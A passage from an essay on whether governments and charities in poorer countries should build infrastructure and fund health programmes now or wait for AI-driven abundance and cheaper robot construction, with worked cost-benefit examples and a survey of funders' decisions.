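On the other hand, governments that no longer needed their citizens' labour might share less with them. Rethink Priorities warns that they would have less reason to invest in people's skills and in infrastructure. Klinova, in *The case for a global push*, warns that wealth from AI may stay heavily concentrated, and calls for both redistribution and AI built for poorer countries. A funder should therefore allow for some chance that abundance exists for decades without reaching a particular village. A road built there now would then keep nearly all its value.

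### Building now or waiting

Cheap cognitive work could make roads and power grids more valuable. According to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), poorer countries could use AI to make a century's progress in ten years, but only if their governments quickly improve power supplies, internet access, skills and institutions. Schools need electricity to use AI tutors, but almost a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack a reliable supply and more than two-thirds lack secure internet access, according to The Corner's *World Bank sees AI as opportunity for developing countries to accelerate growth*.

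Economic theory supports the same conclusion. In the simplified economy used earlier to illustrate what happens to wages, a third of income goes to cognitive work, and making that work unlimited raises the value of one more machine or building 2.25-fold if nobody changes jobs. In a poorer country where the share was 15 percent, the value would rise only 1.4-fold, but even that would offset much of the risk that abundance arrives early.

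The World Bank's idea of a century of progress in a decade is best read as an aspiration. The International Monetary Fund has estimated that AI could raise sub-Saharan Africa's output by about 4 percent over ten years under the right circumstances, or about 0.4 percent a year, according to Daily Sabah's *AI gives lifeline to developing nations in weak growth era*. Some of the early gains don't require a new electricity grid. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) recommends "small AI", low-cost tools that work through voice calls and text messages on basic phones, even where electricity and internet access are limited.

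The case for waiting is that robots may eventually make construction much cheaper. Suppose a road costs $10 million today, brings $1.5 million of benefits a year, and will cost half as much once robots can build it. Unspent money earns 5 percent a year. If robots arrive in three years, waiting for them saves $5.7 million in today's money and gives up $4.1 million of benefits, so it is better to wait. If they take ten years, waiting saves $6.9 million but gives up $11.6 million. Waiting is worthwhile only if robots arrive within about four and a half years.

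Halving the cost is probably too optimistic. For an American house, free office work and robots that halved the cost of site labour would save about 26 percent. If the road became 26 percent cheaper, it would be worth waiting at most two and a half years to build it. Builders in Rwanda pay much less for labour, so robots would save them even less. If prices of physical goods rise before they fall, cheap construction will come some years after capable robots, so even a 3-year lag is too long to delay building a good road.

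If a mediocre road brought only $700,000 of benefits a year, it would be worth waiting more than 16 years for its cost to halve. Governments can reasonably postpone such projects and use AI in the meantime to improve the plans for the better ones.

Some projects could also lose their purpose. Rethink Priorities warns that automation in rich countries may close off the usual route out of poverty, in which workers leave farms for factories that export cheap goods. A government that builds an industrial zone for clothing factories is relying on robots to lag for a long time, because sewing robots would remove its wage advantage. Rural clinics and water pipes are safer choices, since people will need them whatever happens to exports.

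Waiting does further harm when the project is an organisation. A health programme that stops for five years loses its nurses, managers and suppliers, and may need years to rebuild. Clinical trial networks and drug regulators also take a long time to set up, and poorer countries will need both if AI produces many new treatments. Even rich countries have slow procedures. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because of a rule requiring 15 days' notice.

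### Climate spending

Much climate spending is like the dam, because most of the benefits come decades later. If abundance arrived in 13 years, people could afford air conditioning and sea walls, and cheap machines might remove carbon dioxide from the air. Cutting emissions today would then be less valuable, though abundance would not bring back extinct species or melted ice sheets.

But the boom could make warming much worse. If energy output doubled in four years with the same mix of fuels, annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels would rise from nearly 40 billion tonnes to nearly 80 billion. Governments and investors would choose between coal and solar plants largely on cost and how quickly they could be built, so making clean power cheaper before the boom could affect far more emissions than it would in an economy growing at 3 percent a year. Today's case for cutting emissions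 would mostly hold if robots lagged far behind AI, but a short lag would shift the priority to clean technology that can expand very fast.

Helping poor farmers adapt can benefit them within a season. Rethink Priorities reports that weather services sent by text message raised yields in sub-Saharan Africa by up to 66 percent. That is a best case, and trials of phone advice to farmers found an average gain of only 4 percent. But forecasts are cheap to send, and AI is making them more accurate.

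### What funders have said and done

The clearest response from a large funder is Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), which announced in July a more than fivefold increase from $175 million. GiveWell is a research group that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. The money pays for work such as taking vaccines to children in remote parts of the Congo, adding iron to flour in India and giving infants in Burkina Faso an antibiotic that cut child deaths by about 14 percent in a large trial. These programmes help people quickly, so little of the money would be wasted if abundance arrived early.

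AI was only a secondary reason for the increase. The main reasons were that Coefficient Giving expects much more money for this kind of work in future, and wants to save lives now, while it is cheaper, and to help charities grow. It has doubled what it will pay for a year of healthy life, to $100. It also expects that transformative AI, if the world handles it safely, could reduce the need for aid, which favours spending a fixed budget sooner. Two of its senior staff disagree about how soon such AI will arrive.

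Alexander Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that people who expected advanced AI soon had made much more accurate predictions than he had. The organisation is now looking for ways to act more urgently across all its work.

The AI boom is also the source of the money Coefficient Giving expects from new donors. Anthropic's seven founders have all pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and observers expect tens of billions of dollars to go to charity after Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares, according to IHP's *The new global health philanthropists are in a hurry to do good* (2026). If that money arrives, it will pay for many of the cheapest ways to save lives, and that is a reason to spend now even if robots take 30 years. If share prices collapse first, charities that have expanded quickly could run short of money.

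Smaller donors have reached similar conclusions. In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, ScienceMon (2025), a biologist, reasoned that it was best to give generously to global health now, because a disastrous superintelligence would leave no one able to help in 2040 and a wonderful one would leave no one needing help. This omits the possibility that AI becomes highly capable while robots lag, in which case many people would still need help then. An employee of the Against Malaria Foundation wrote in *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas* that AI timelines made no difference to the daily work of distributing nets, as one would expect of a programme whose benefits arrive within three years.

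Others see good reasons to save some money for later. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss why donations could be valuable during and after a rapid improvement in AI, for instance to buy AI labour for neglected problems. While robots lagged behind, AI labour would be cheap and could design vaccines or plan clinics, but a charity would still need money to pay nurses and builders.

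Few funders have prepared for that situation. In its June 2026 *Request for Proposals*, Coefficient Giving acknowledged that the vast majority of its work on health and economic growth did not focus on transformative AI. It offered $10 million to $30 million for projects with that focus, including trial networks in poorer countries and tax systems that could keep working if wages fell. That is at most 3 percent of what it is spending on GiveWell's recommendations this year.
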